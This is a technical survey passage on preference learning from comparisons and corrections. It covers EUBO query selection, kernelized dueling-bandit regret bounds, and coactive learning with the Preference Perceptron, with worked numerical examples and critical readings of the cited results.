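If the posterior is normal, this equals μ′ + mΦ(m/√v) + √v φ(m/√v), where μ′ is the mean utility of x′, m is the mean of U(x) − U(x′), and φ is the standard normal density. EUBO is high when both options might be very good and the learner doesn't know which is better. If a car is compared with itself, EUBO is only that car's expected utility, so the comparison adds nothing to the score.

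Lin and colleagues prove that, if the answer contains no error, the pair with the highest EUBO is also the best question to ask a buyer who will receive one recommendation straight afterwards. Whatever the question, the learner would recommend some car y after one answer and some car y′ after the other. Asking the buyer to choose between y and y′ directly must do at least as well on average, because she then always gets the better of the two.

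In the example, A and C each have an expected utility of 0.53. If the buyer answers without noise, asking them to choose between A and C raises the expected utility of the recommendation to 1.60, a gain of 1.07. A second theorem shows that the noise used here reduces this gain by at most 0.30, so the expected gain is at least 0.77.

EUBO therefore suits a learner that needs low regret on a known list of options. Information gain is better if the learner must predict comparisons across the whole catalogue, or if next month's cars will be different.

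### Preference exploration

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which outcomes are achievable. A car designer can choose the thickness of several parts, but has to run a slow simulation to find out how heavy and how safe the car would be. Bayesian optimization is a standard method for such problems. It fits a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. But it needs a single number to maximize, and designers often can't say how much extra weight they would accept for more safety.

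Lin and colleagues use two Gaussian processes, one to model how designs lead to outcomes and one to model the utility of those outcomes. Their method alternates between batches of experiments and "preference exploration", in which the designer compares pairs of outcomes. The outcomes can be hypothetical, so the designer doesn't have to wait for an experiment before answering.

A hypothetical outcome may also be impossible, such as a car that is both extremely light and extremely safe. To avoid wasting questions on such outcomes, the learner draws a new plausible function for each question from its model of how designs determine outcomes. It then asks only about outcomes that some design would produce if that function were correct.

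The tests used simulated designers who gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. On problems that included vehicle safety and the design of a car's cab, EUBO restricted to plausible outcomes did at least as well as every alternative. Information gain with the same restriction was only slightly worse. EUBO without the restriction also did worse, because it asked about outcomes that no design could achieve. Restricting the questions to plausible outcomes thus seems to matter at least as much as the choice between the two criteria.

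The timing of the questions mattered less. With EUBO, asking all 75 questions after the first batch of experiments worked about as well as asking 25 after each of three batches. This would be convenient for a busy designer, though real people may change their minds when they see what the experiments produce.

### Constructing a question directly

Scoring every pair is slow, so Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, calculate where a good pair should lie. They assume that a person has an ideal point w and prefers options closer to it. They also argue that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical, and when they are so different that there is little common ground for comparing them. Their response model makes the noise in each option's perceived squared distance proportional to that squared distance:

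P(x ≻ x′) = F((b − a) / (σ√(a² + b²)))

Here a and b are the squared distances of x and x′ from the ideal point, F is the logistic function, and σ sets the amount of noise.

Suppose someone's ideal room temperature is 21 °C and σ = 0.3. She chooses 20 °C over 23 °C with probability 92 per cent, but 20 °C over 19.9 °C with probability only 61 per cent. She also chooses 11 °C over 32 °C with probability 61 per cent, because only the ratio of the two options' distances from her ideal matters, and it is 1 to 1.1 in both cases.

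If one option is exactly at the ideal point, this ratio makes the probability 97 per cent whatever the other option is. The model therefore predicts that she can tell 21 °C from 21.1 °C as reliably as from 35 °C. So it captures the difficulty of comparing two options that are both far from what a person wants, but not the general claim about near-identical or very dissimilar pairs.

The Info-Synth method places the two options on opposite sides of the current estimate of w, along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain, much as the polyhedral method does. It then searches for the best distance between the options, starting with each one √(total variance) from the estimate. If the estimate is 21 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the search starts with 19 °C and 23 °C. The options generally move closer together as the estimate improves.

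When the learner can use only existing options, it first filters for pairs that resemble the ideal question and then calculates the information gain of those that remain. Nadagouda and colleagues report three sets of results:

| Test | Source of the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | simulated users | more accurate than random questions; better than an earlier synthesis method when noise was higher, about equal when it was very low |
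| Summaries of Reddit posts | recorded choices of three people | about as accurate as scoring every pair, with much less computing time per question |
| Tuning three settings of a simulated robot's controller | a program that measured tracking error | lowest error in every scenario |

The saving in computation is the best-supported result. The artificial tests averaged only five runs, and the earlier synthesis method was designed for a different response model. No experiment tested whether people find very dissimilar options hard to compare. The robot test can't support that idea, because the program that replaced the human became more reliable as the gap in tracking error grew.

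Info-Synth is fast because it assumes the utility has a simple shape. The utility falls with squared distance from an ideal point, so it has only one peak, and it is linear once the squared length of x is added as a feature. Alice has three favourite room temperatures, but the method would look for a single ideal temperature, which doesn't exist.

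## How much more feedback does a kernelized utility need?

A linear utility with six features has six weights to learn, but a kernelized utility can have infinitely many, so its number of weights doesn't indicate how many comparisons the learner needs. The theory instead uses a norm, which measures how complex a particular utility is, and the information gain, which measures how many of the kernel's features matter after a given number of comparisons.

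### The utilities a kernel allows

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel K contains every utility of the form

U(x) = Σ aᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

together with the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is

‖U‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

This is the squared length of the shortest weight vector that produces U in the kernel's feature space, the same quantity that the maximum-margin method minimizes.

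With the same four cars and the kernel K = s + s², a buyer's utility has a squared norm of 1/6 if she assigns ½ to every red car and −½ to every black car. The squared norm is 1/2 if she instead assigns ½ to red sports cars and black minivans and −½ to the other two. Her preferences are equally strong in both cases, but the second utility depends on combinations of features.

The space gets its name from the "reproducing" property, which *Efficient kernelized bandit algorithms via exploration distributions* (2025) states as U(x) = ⟨U, K(·, x)⟩. It follows that

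|U(x) − U(x′)| ≤ ‖U‖ √(K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′))

so a utility with a small norm can't change much between similar options. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length-scale of 1.5 °C, a utility that rises by 1 between 20 and 23 °C needs a norm of at least 0.76. If it rises by 1 between 20 and 20.5 °C, it needs a norm of at least 3.0.

The results below assume that the learner knows the right kernel, scaled so that K(x, x) is at most 1, and an upper bound B on ‖U‖.

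### Counting the features that matter

The maximum information gain is

Γ(T) = max ½ log det(I + G/λ)

where G is the matrix from the kernel method, with one entry for every pair of comparisons, and λ is the strength of the penalty on the norm. The maximum is over all ways of choosing T comparisons. In a Gaussian process with normal noise, this is the most information that T observations can provide about the function, as *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) explains.

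To see why Γ(T) replaces the number of features, write the kernel as

K(x, x′) = Σ γₘ φₘ(x) φₘ(x′), with γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ …

Feature m is √γₘ φₘ(x). If γₘ is tiny, the feature hardly affects the utility, and the learner needs around 1/γₘ comparisons to detect it through the noise. After T comparisons, the learner can therefore detect only the features with γₘ above roughly 1/T. Γ(T) is about the number of these features, up to logarithmic factors.

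The Matérn kernel resembles the squared-exponential kernel but allows rougher functions. Its parameter ν sets the smoothness, and the squared-exponential kernel is the limit as ν grows. With d original features, its γₘ shrinks like m^−(1+2ν/d), so about T^(d/(2ν+d)) features matter after T comparisons. For the three standard kernels, Γ(T) grows as follows, ignoring logarithmic factors for Matérn:

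- linear: d log T
- squared-exponential: (log T)^(d+1)
- Matérn: T^(d/(2ν+d))

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) introduced bounds of this kind, but its bound for Matérn kernels was loose. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) proved the rate above, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

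With ν = 2.5 and two features, as in the mini-golf study, T^(d/(2ν+d)) is about 7 after 1,000 comparisons. With ten features, as in the swimming-robot simulation, it is 100. The squared-exponential rate contains only logarithms, but with ten features the formula gives (log T)¹¹, which is larger than T until T reaches about 5 × 10¹⁷.

### A learner that pays for its questions

In the problem that these papers study, the learner offers two options at each step, sees which one the user prefers, and pays for offering bad options. Its regret after T steps is

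R(T) = Σ [U(x*) − ½(U(xₜ) + U(xₜ′))]

The regret stops growing only when both options are as good as the best one, x*. A learner succeeds in the long run if its regret is sublinear, meaning that the average R(T)/T goes to zero. (Regret takes another form when the user corrects the learner's suggestions, which the next section covers.)

Some of the papers replace the utility gap with the probability that the user prefers x* to the option offered, minus ½. If utilities lie between −5 and 5, the utility gap is between 4 and 20 times this probability gap, so the choice doesn't affect the growth rates.

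All the papers use the Bradley–Terry model, and its curve causes a difficulty. When one car is far better than another, the buyer almost always picks it, and making the gap even larger hardly changes her answers. The constant κ measures how bad this can get:

κ = the largest value of 1/(P(1 − P)) over all pairs, where P = P(x ≻ x′)

For two equally good cars, 1/(P(1 − P)) is 4. κ is 9.5 if the largest gap in utility is 2, and about 22,000 if the gap is 10. A regret bound proportional to κ is therefore too loose to be useful for a catalogue that contains some very bad options.

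### Choosing the pair as a game

Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, fit the utility by maximum likelihood with a penalty on its norm, and then put a confidence interval around every predicted choice probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability for every pair, at every step, is within β × σ of the prediction. Here σ is the standard deviation that a Gaussian process with noise variance λκ would still have for the difference in utility, and

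β = B + ½√((2κ/λ)(Γ(t) + log(1/δ)))

These intervals are very cautious. Suppose the catalogue has only two unrelated options, their utilities differ by 2, and λ = 1. The user picks the better one 88 per cent of the time, and an ordinary significance test would usually detect this in fewer than 20 answers. With δ = 0.05, the formula's interval excludes one half only after about 1,770 answers, even with Γ left out. The formula has to hold for all pairs at all times, and the ordinary test does not, but the theory is still a better guide to growth rates than to the number of questions a person should expect.

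The algorithm, MaxMinLCB, uses the lower bounds of these intervals to choose a pair. For each candidate x, it finds the alternative x′ that gives the lowest lower bound on P(x ≻ x′). It then chooses the x for which this lowest value is highest and pairs it with that alternative. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's reply.

Suppose the learner's intervals for three cars are 60 ± 15 per cent for A over B, 55 ± 30 for A over C, and 45 ± 30 for B over C. A's worst case is 25 per cent, against C. B and C each have a worst case of 15 per cent. The algorithm therefore offers A and C, which tests the likely favourite against the rival whose chances against it are most uncertain.

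Pásztor and colleagues prove that the regret grows at most like κ²Γ(T)√T. The information gain Γ enters this bound twice. The width β contributes a factor of √Γ. The σ² values for the chosen pairs sum to at most a constant times Γ, so the σ values sum to at most about √(TΓ). Multiplying this by the √Γ from β gives Γ√T.

If Γ(T) grows as fast as √T, the bound grows at least as fast as T and guarantees nothing. For the Matérn kernel this happens when d ≥ 2ν, which means five or more features when ν = 2.5. Pásztor and colleagues call their Matérn bound sublinear without mentioning this condition.

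They tested MaxMinLCB for 2,000 steps on seven standard test functions and on restaurant reviews from Yelp, against five other rules for choosing pairs. All six rules used the same confidence intervals. A simpler rule called MultiSBM had lower average regret than MaxMinLCB on four of the eight problems, although the paper reports that MaxMinLCB "consistently outperforms" the others. On Yelp, MaxMinLCB's regret was 175 ± 22 and MultiSBM's was 199 ± 25. At those levels of regret, users would on average have preferred their best restaurant to the ones offered about 59 per cent of the time with MaxMinLCB and 60 per cent with MultiSBM.

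### Eliminating options in rounds

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) removes one factor of √Γ by changing when the learner uses the answers. Its algorithm, MR-LPF, divides the T comparisons into a few rounds of increasing length. For T = 10,000, the rounds have 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,625 comparisons, with 112 left over.

Each time the learner asks a question within a round, it asks about the pair of remaining options with the largest σ. At the end of the round, it fits the utility to that round's answers and drops every option that the user very probably likes less than another remaining option.

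σ depends on which pairs the learner has asked about but not on the answers, so the learner could choose all of a round's questions before the round starts. The answers are then independent of the choice of questions, and a simpler argument gives confidence intervals without the factor √Γ. The regret bound becomes √(Γ(T)T), which is sublinear for every Matérn kernel.

Working in rounds also limits the effect of κ. If the first round is long enough, the options that survive it are close enough in utility that the user prefers any one of them to any other with probability P between ¼ and ¾. For such pairs, 1/(P(1 − P)) is at most 16/3, so 6 can replace κ in the confidence intervals from the second round on.

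But κ still determines how long the first round must be. The theorem holds only when T is at least some constant T₀, and the condition in the proof makes T₀ grow at least as fast as κ⁴. For 275 options, a 5 per cent chance of failure, λ = 1 and utility gaps of at most 2, T₀ is more than 60 million comparisons. If gaps can reach 10, T₀ is more than 10²¹. Kayal and colleagues write that their bounds "eliminate the dependency on κ", but this is true only of the growth rate once T reaches T₀.

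The same analysis shows how many comparisons the learner needs to find one good option. If the user should prefer the best option to the learner's choice with probability at most ½ + ε, the number is of order 1/ε² for linear and squared-exponential kernels and 1/ε^(2+d/ν) for Matérn kernels, ignoring logarithms. (With error-free answers and a linear utility, order d log(1/ε) is enough.)

These rates are the same as for a learner that sees a noisy numerical rating of each option, even though a comparison provides only one bit. Kayal and colleagues give an informal reason why comparisons can't do better. A learner can turn two noisy ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher, so if n comparisons are enough, 2n ratings are too. This isn't a proof, because the known lower bound for ratings assumes normal noise, while the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise.

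In experiments, MR-LPF had lower regret than MaxMinLCB on one-dimensional test functions and on the Yelp data. Its regret is high at first and falls sharply at the end of each round, so someone who stops early will have answered mostly exploratory questions. The Yelp test involved no real comparisons. Its 2,563 reviews of 275 restaurants by 20 users cover less than half of the possible ratings, and an algorithm filled in the rest.

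### Keeping κ out of the main term

Earlier methods for linear utilities had regret bounds of order κd√T. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, bring this down to d√T + κd³, so κ no longer multiplies the term that grows with T. Their algorithm, GINOP, offers the pair that maximizes

Û(x) + Û(x′) + ω(x, x′)

where ω is the learner's uncertainty about the difference in utility. For the buyer who has said that she prefers A to B and C to D, we can use one standard deviation from the Gaussian process in place of ω. The score is then 3.73 for "A or C?" and 1.61 for "B or D?". Information gain rated these two questions equally, but GINOP's rule also takes into account that offering B and D costs more.

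As the learner improves, both options approach the best one, and their utilities become nearly equal. The logistic curve is steepest where the utilities are equal, so the answers become most sensitive to small differences. Large gaps matter only early on, which is why κ appears only in a term that doesn't grow with T. That term can still dominate for a long time. With six features and ignoring constants, κd³ exceeds d√T until T is about 120,000 for κ = 9.5, and until T is about 600 billion for κ = 22,000.

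For linear utilities, the main term matches a known lower bound of order d√T, so no algorithm can improve its dependence on d or T. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) proves a smaller lower bound, √(dT), for a fixed number of options. The two lower bounds are consistent because the d√T bound applies to very large sets of options. The bound of Kayal and colleagues also contains a factor of √log(number of options), which turns √(dT) into d√T when the number of options is exponential in d. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (2022) proves a lower bound even for a more lenient measure of regret, which counts only the better of the two options offered.

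For kernelized utilities, GINOP's regret bound is Γ√T + κΓ³. Its main term is larger than that of Kayal and colleagues by a factor of √Γ, and for Matérn kernels κΓ³ is the smaller term only if ν > 3d/2. In a test with 30 options and one feature, GINOP had clearly lower regret than MaxMinLCB and about the same as MR-LPF. GINOP's advantages are therefore mainly its theoretical results for linear utilities and a guarantee that also covers utilities that are neither linear nor kernelized.

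### One comparison for a whole sequence of decisions

*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) studies a learner that makes H decisions in a row, each affecting the next situation. In every episode, the learner tries two policies (rules for choosing actions) from the same starting point, and the user says only which whole sequence was better. The learner has to work out which decisions made it better.

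The PROSTO algorithm estimates a reward for individual decisions from comparisons of whole sequences, and separately learns how actions lead to new situations. To make the policies explore, it adds random noise to its reward estimate for each policy, with more noise where there is less evidence. It uses noise because it can't calculate in advance how informative a sequence will be, which depends on situations that can't be known beforehand.

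Pavlovic and colleagues prove that the regret is sublinear in the number of episodes for every Matérn kernel, if both the rewards and the transitions between situations lie in the kernel's space. The computation takes polynomial time. But the whole bound is multiplied by κ, which now depends on the total reward of a sequence. For a sequence of ten decisions, each worth between 0 and 1, κ is about 22,000. They leave open whether the rate is the best possible.

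### The rates side by side

If regret after T comparisons grows like T^a, the average regret shrinks like T^(a−1), and halving it takes 2^(1/(1−a)) times as many comparisons. The table gives this factor for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5. The factor ignores constants and logarithms, so it applies only once T is large.

| Utility and result | Regret bound | Factor, 2 features | Factor, 10 features |
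|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, earlier methods | κd√T | 4 | 4 |
| Linear, Ben Yahmed and colleagues | d√T + κd³ | 4 | 4 |
| Linear, lower bound | d√T | 4 | 4 |
| Matérn, Pásztor and colleagues | κ²Γ√T | 25 | no guarantee |
| Matérn, Kayal and colleagues | √(ΓT) | 7 | 64 |
| Matérn, Ben Yahmed and colleagues | Γ√T + κΓ³ | 128 | no guarantee |
| Matérn, lower bound with numerical ratings | T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) | 7 | 64 |
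| Matérn, sequences, Pavlovic and colleagues | κH^2.5 K^0.80 or κH^2.5 K^0.97 (K episodes) | 33 | about 1 billion |

With two features, a kernelized utility is practical, since halving the average regret takes 7 times as many comparisons, compared with 4 times for a linear utility. With ten features, it takes 64 times as many, and the lower bound suggests that a better algorithm wouldn't help. This fits the swimming-robot simulation, where the Gaussian process didn't catch up with the linear model.

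### When the kernel or the norm bound is wrong

In practice, the learner doesn't know which kernel to use or how large B should be. If B is too large, the confidence intervals are wider than necessary and the learner wastes questions. If B is too small, the intervals may not contain the true probabilities. This is especially risky for MR-LPF, because it never reconsiders an option it has dropped by mistake.

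The utility may also lie outside the kernel's space. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) assumes that the true function is within ε, at every option, of some function in the space with norm at most B. Its regret bound for numerical ratings is Γ√T + √Γ Tε. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) improves this to √(ΓT) + Tε. The last term in both bounds grows at least in proportion to T, so neither guarantees an average regret below about ε, however much feedback is collected.

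For a linear utility, ε can be large. If the buyer assigns a utility of ½ to red sports cars and black minivans and −½ to the others, every weighted sum of type and colour is wrong by at least ½ for some car. Pásztor and colleagues saw this effect in a simulation with yes-or-no feedback on single options. On a function with many peaks, a linear learner's regret grew in proportion to T.

A squared-exponential or Matérn kernel can make ε as small as we like for any continuous utility, but only by allowing a larger B. For Matérn kernels, a larger B can require much more feedback. With numerical ratings, an earlier lower bound implies that regret must grow as a power of B, and *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025) proves an upper bound that grows as the same power. So the flexible learner can eventually reach a lower error than the linear learner, but it may need far more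 than the 40 or so answers that people gave in the heart transplant study.

A wrong length-scale causes similar problems. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) describes two remedies from earlier work. One shortens the length-scale on a fixed schedule, regardless of the data, until the kernel's space is sure to contain the true function, and it explores more than necessary. The other keeps a list of candidate kernels and allows for uncertainty about which one is right. Both remedies use numerical ratings. MaxMinLCB, MR-LPF and PROSTO take the kernel as given.

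## What can be learned when the user moves first?

A car buyer usually browses a website without waiting for it to ask her questions. If the site recommends a car and she settles on another, the learner can treat her choice as a comparison in which she prefers her car to the recommended one. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) named this arrangement coactive learning, and *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) extended the theory and experiments.

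People already give this kind of feedback online. If a search engine lists results A, B, C and D, and the user clicks B and D, she would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C. Someone may also rent a movie other than the one recommended, or correct a few words in a machine translation. In each case the user's version is better than the learner's, but it need not be the best possible.

In the previous section, the learner picked both options. Researchers call this problem dueling bandits, where a bandit is a learner that finds out about an option only by trying it. The table compares four kinds of feedback.

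| Problem | The learner offers | The learner finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | one option | the utility of that option |
| Learning from experts | one option | the utility of every option |
| Dueling bandits | two options | which of the two is better |
| Coactive learning | one option | another option that is better |

Let xₜ be the option that the learner offers in round t, yₜ the one the user returns, and xₜ* the best one available. The stock may change between rounds, as it does when a search engine receives a new query. Regret now counts a single offered option and is an average over T rounds:

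REG_T = (1/T) Σ [U(xₜ*) − U(xₜ)]

### The Preference Perceptron

The basic algorithm, which already appears in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011), assumes a linear utility and has four steps:

1. Start with w₁ = 0.
2. In round t, offer the option xₜ with the highest score wₜ·φ(x).
3. Receive the user's option yₜ.
4. Set wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(yₜ) − φ(xₜ), and go back to step 2.

Suppose the buyer cares only about boot space and fuel economy, with true weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and that four cars are in stock.

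| Car | Boot space, fuel economy | True utility | Score at w = (3, −2) | Score at w = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (2, 9) | 4.1 | −12 | 13 |
| F | (5, 7) | 5.6 | 1 | 17 |
| G | (8, 4) | 6.8 | 16 | 20 |
| H | (9, 1) | 6.6 | 25 | 19 |

At first every car scores zero, so the learner picks one at random, say E. The buyer returns F. The update is (5, 7) − (2, 9) = (3, −2), which gives fuel economy a negative weight because F has less of it than E. The learner therefore offers H, which has the least fuel economy, and the buyer returns G. This adds (8, 4) − (9, 1) = (−1, 3), so the weights become (2, 1). The learner now offers G, the buyer's favourite. She has nothing to correct, so the weights don't change.

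The learner does not have to choose which question to ask, and it needs no response model. Each correction gives a direction in which the user's utility rises, and the learner takes a step in that direction. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the same update as a gradient step within a more general method for robots.

### How good must a correction be?

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure a correction by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. Feedback is strictly α-informative if, in every round,

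U(yₜ) − U(xₜ) ≥ α[U(xₜ*) − U(xₜ)]

for some fixed α above 0 and at most 1. (This α describes the user and has nothing to do with the αᵢ of the kernel method.) In the first round, the buyer moved from a utility of 4.1 to 5.6 when the best car was worth 6.8. She gained 1.5 out of a possible 2.7, or 56 per cent. In the second round she gained everything there was to gain. Her feedback is therefore strictly α-informative for α = 0.5.

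Real users sometimes do worse, so the general definition has an error term ξₜ:

U(yₜ) − U(xₜ) = α[U(xₜ*) − U(xₜ)] − ξₜ

For α = 0.5, the buyer had to gain at least 1.35 in the first round. If she had moved to a car worth 4.5, she would have gained 0.4, and ξ₁ would be 0.95. If she had mistakenly moved to a car worth 3.6, ξ₁ would be 1.85. Any behaviour satisfies this equation for some values of ξₜ, so we learn nothing about a user from the definition until we know how large her errors are. The algorithm does not use α or the errors.

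### Why the regret shrinks

Let R be the length of the longest feature vector and w* the user's true weights. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

REG_T ≤ (1/αT) Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

The proof has three steps. The first shows that the learned weights can't grow quickly. By the update rule,

‖w_{T+1}‖² = ‖w_T‖² + 2w_T·(φ(y_T) − φ(x_T)) + ‖φ(y_T) − φ(x_T)‖²

The middle term is never positive, because the learner offered the option with the highest score and the user's option can't score higher. The last term is at most (2R)². The squared length starts at zero, so after T rounds it is at most 4R²T, and the length is at most 2R√T.

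The second step relates the weights to the improvements that the user has made. Each update adds φ(yₜ) − φ(xₜ), so

w*·w_{T+1} = Σ [U(yₜ) − U(xₜ)]

In the car example, (0.7, 0.3)·(2, 1) = 1.7, the sum of the buyer's gains of 1.5 and 0.2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at most ‖w*‖ times the length of w_{T+1}. The gains therefore add up to at most 2R‖w*‖√T.

The third step replaces each gain with α times that round's regret, minus ξₜ. This gives

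αT × REG_T − Σ ξₜ ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

and dividing by αT gives the bound. The idea is that the total gain can grow only like √T. If each correction closes at least a fixed share of the gap to the best option, the gaps have to get smaller.

For R = ‖w*‖ = 1, α = 0.5, T = 1600 and no errors, the bound is 2/(0.5 × 40) = 0.1. Utilities then lie between −1 and 1, so the worst possible regret is 2. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

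No algorithm can improve on the √T rate in every case. Shivaswamy and Joachims construct a problem in which each round depends on a new feature, so the learner has to guess and always guesses wrong. Even though the user always returns the best option, the average regret is 2/√T, which equals the upper bound for α = 1. But this problem needs as many features as rounds. When there are few features, a more elaborate version of the algorithm can make the average loss shrink like log(T)/T for some measures of loss.

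### The same algorithm with a kernel

The weights are always a sum of differences, one for each correction, so the kernel trick works as before. After t rounds, the estimated utility is

Û(x) = Σ [K(yₛ, x) − K(xₛ, x)], summed over s from 1 to t

This has the same form as the maximum-margin utility, except that every correction has equal weight. The learner only adds each new pair to a list, so it doesn't need to solve a dual problem.

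The regret bound also holds in the kernel's feature space, because the proof uses only lengths and inner products. There, R² is the largest value of K(x, x) and ‖w*‖ is the norm of the true utility. This kernel version of the bound follows from the linear proof, but Shivaswamy and Joachims did not publish it. Their 2012 paper mentions kernels only as a possible way to lower the regret. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues later developed a theory of coactive learning for non-linear models, with people's edits to a language model's text as the corrections. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) also analyzes this kind of feedback.

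Consider again the buyer who prefers red sports cars and black minivans. Suppose the site has only the two sports cars, A and B, in odd weeks and only the two minivans, C and D, in even weeks. A linear learner that offers B gets the correction A and increases its weight on red. The next week it offers the red minivan D and gets the correction C, which returns the weights to zero. If it breaks ties at random, it keeps offering the wrong car two weeks out of three on average, which is worse than choosing at random every week.

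With the kernel K = s + s², the same two corrections give A and C a utility of 2, and B and D a utility of −2. The learner makes two mistakes and then always offers the right car.

The number of features does not appear in the bound. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds for any kernel, whereas halving the best bound in the previous section took 64 times as many comparisons for a Matérn kernel with ten features. The difference comes from what the theory assumes about the user. A learner that picks both options has to search for good ones itself, which is harder when there are many features. In coactive learning, the user does the searching, and the bound assumes that she closes a share α of the gap every time, however hard that is. The bound also rises with the norm of her utility.

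### Finding the option to offer

The proof requires the learner to offer the option with the highest score. With a linear utility, finding that option can be easy even when there are many options. Ten search results have 3.6 million possible orders, but if a ranking's utility is the sum of its documents' scores, with lower positions weighted less, the learner only has to sort the documents by score.

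This shortcut generally fails with a kernel on whole rankings, because a document's value may depend on which others appear above it. The learner would have to search all 3.6 million orders or accept a good one that may not be the best. Even for a simple list of cars, scoring one car after 1,600 corrections requires computing 3,200 kernel values.

A similar guarantee holds for an approximate search if its errors stay small. If the offered option's score is always within ε of the highest, the first step of the proof still works with √(4R² + 2ε) in place of 2R. But scores tend to grow as corrections add up, so the search must become increasingly precise to stay within a fixed ε.

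*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) drops the assumption that anyone can find the best option. In its example of planning a route through many cities, the learner offers a route that it estimates no single small change would improve, and an expert then makes small changes as long as each one is worthwhile. The paper bounds the number of changes instead of the regret. If every change improves the route by at least 0.1, and R = ‖w*‖ = 1, the expert makes at most 0.5 changes per problem on average over 1,600 problems.

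A second version multiplies each update by the number of changes the expert had to make. For the same numbers, its bound is 400 changes in total, however many problems follow. In simulations it usually beat the other versions when the expert used a feature that the learner lacked, though it was the worst on one noise-free task. Counting changes suits someone who wants to save the expert's time, but a route that needs no more small changes can still be far from the best one.

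### Corrections from clicks

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether users return something better, using data from an earlier study in which 16 students each used Google to answer ten questions. For each question, the researchers took the results of the student's first search and moved everything she clicked to the top, including results she found by rewording the search. Five other students judged how relevant the results were. The researchers then compared the original and reordered rankings on a standard score that adds up the relevance of the top ten results and gives more weight to higher positions.

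The ranking inferred from clicks was better than the one the student was shown in about 60 per cent of cases and worse in about 10 per cent. In most of the remaining 30 per cent, the two rankings were identical because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. When clicks changed the score, they improved it about six times out of seven. This also held for students who unknowingly received Google's results in reverse order or with the top two swapped, so clicks improved both good and bad rankings.

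The study is small, and the judges rated relevance to a set question, which is not quite the student's own utility. It shows that the corrections were usually improvements, but not how much of the gap they closed.

A more serious problem with clicks is that people tend to click results near the top. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) reports that coactive algorithms can become unstable and ineffective when such biases and other noise are large. It proposes changing the displayed ranking slightly so that position alone doesn't keep favouring the same results. This worked substantially better than existing methods on benchmarks and in a study with users of a live search engine. By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* (2006) found that another learning search engine tolerated a strong preference for top results. However, that study simulated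 its users, so the live study is better evidence about how people behave.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also compared the Preference Perceptron with a dueling-bandit method on search data from Yahoo. The perceptron needed fewer than 100 rounds to match what the dueling-bandit method achieved in about 28,000. This gap is partly due to the design of the test. In the version with noisy feedback, the simulated user looked through ten results and moved the five most relevant to the top. The perceptron used the whole new ranking, while the dueling-bandit method used only which of two rankings was better. The dueling-bandit method also tried random changes to its weights, which made it a much weaker baseline than the algorithms in the previous section. The experiment is good evidence that a correction can carry far more information than a yes-or-no answer, but not that corrections generally reduce the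 number of rounds by a factor of 280.

On the same data, the perceptron ran in about 20 minutes, while a ranking SVM retrained each time the number of examples grew by 10 per cent took 20 hours. The perceptron's regret was about the same as the SVM's with ideal feedback and lower over most of the run with noisy feedback.

### Correcting a robot's movements

Showing a robot the perfect way to move an arm with seven joints is hard, but it is much easier to point out that it shouldn't swing a knife past someone's face. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) let people correct a robot's movements. People could watch the highest-ranked movements in a simulator and pick one better than the first, move the arm by hand at one point along its path, or drag that point on a screen.

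The utility is linear, but its features include combinations of object properties, such as carrying a liquid near something electronic. The learner updates its weights as the Preference Perceptron does. It generates a varied sample of movements and offers the one with the highest score. The regret proof assumes that this movement scores highest among all possible movements, so it doesn't strictly cover a user who moves the arm by hand along a path outside the sample.

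An expert rated the movements in the test set, and the learner scored 1 if its top choice always had the highest available rating. Over the first 20 corrections, it averaged 0.89 on supermarket checkout tasks and 0.85 on household tasks. Hand-written rules scored 0.57 and 0.44. A method that treated every correction as a perfect demonstration scored 0.45 and 0.54, even though its designers chose one of its settings after seeing the results, which gave it an advantage. Evidently, the learner could use people's corrections as improvements, but treating them as examples of ideal behaviour was misleading.

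Five students then trained a real checkout robot on ten tasks each. Each task took on average about three re-rankings, two corrections by hand and 5.5 minutes. The students rated the movements they had taught 3.8 out of 5 and those other students had taught 3.6. The small difference suggests that their preferences were similar, though five people are too few to be sure.

### A non-linear utility from clicks

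*IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) learns a curved utility from clicks without using a kernel. It considers an investor choosing stocks whose returns are uncertain. The system shows her eight stocks with their monthly returns over the past two years. It assumes that she prefers the stocks she clicks earlier to those she clicks later, and prefers all of them to the ones she doesn't click.

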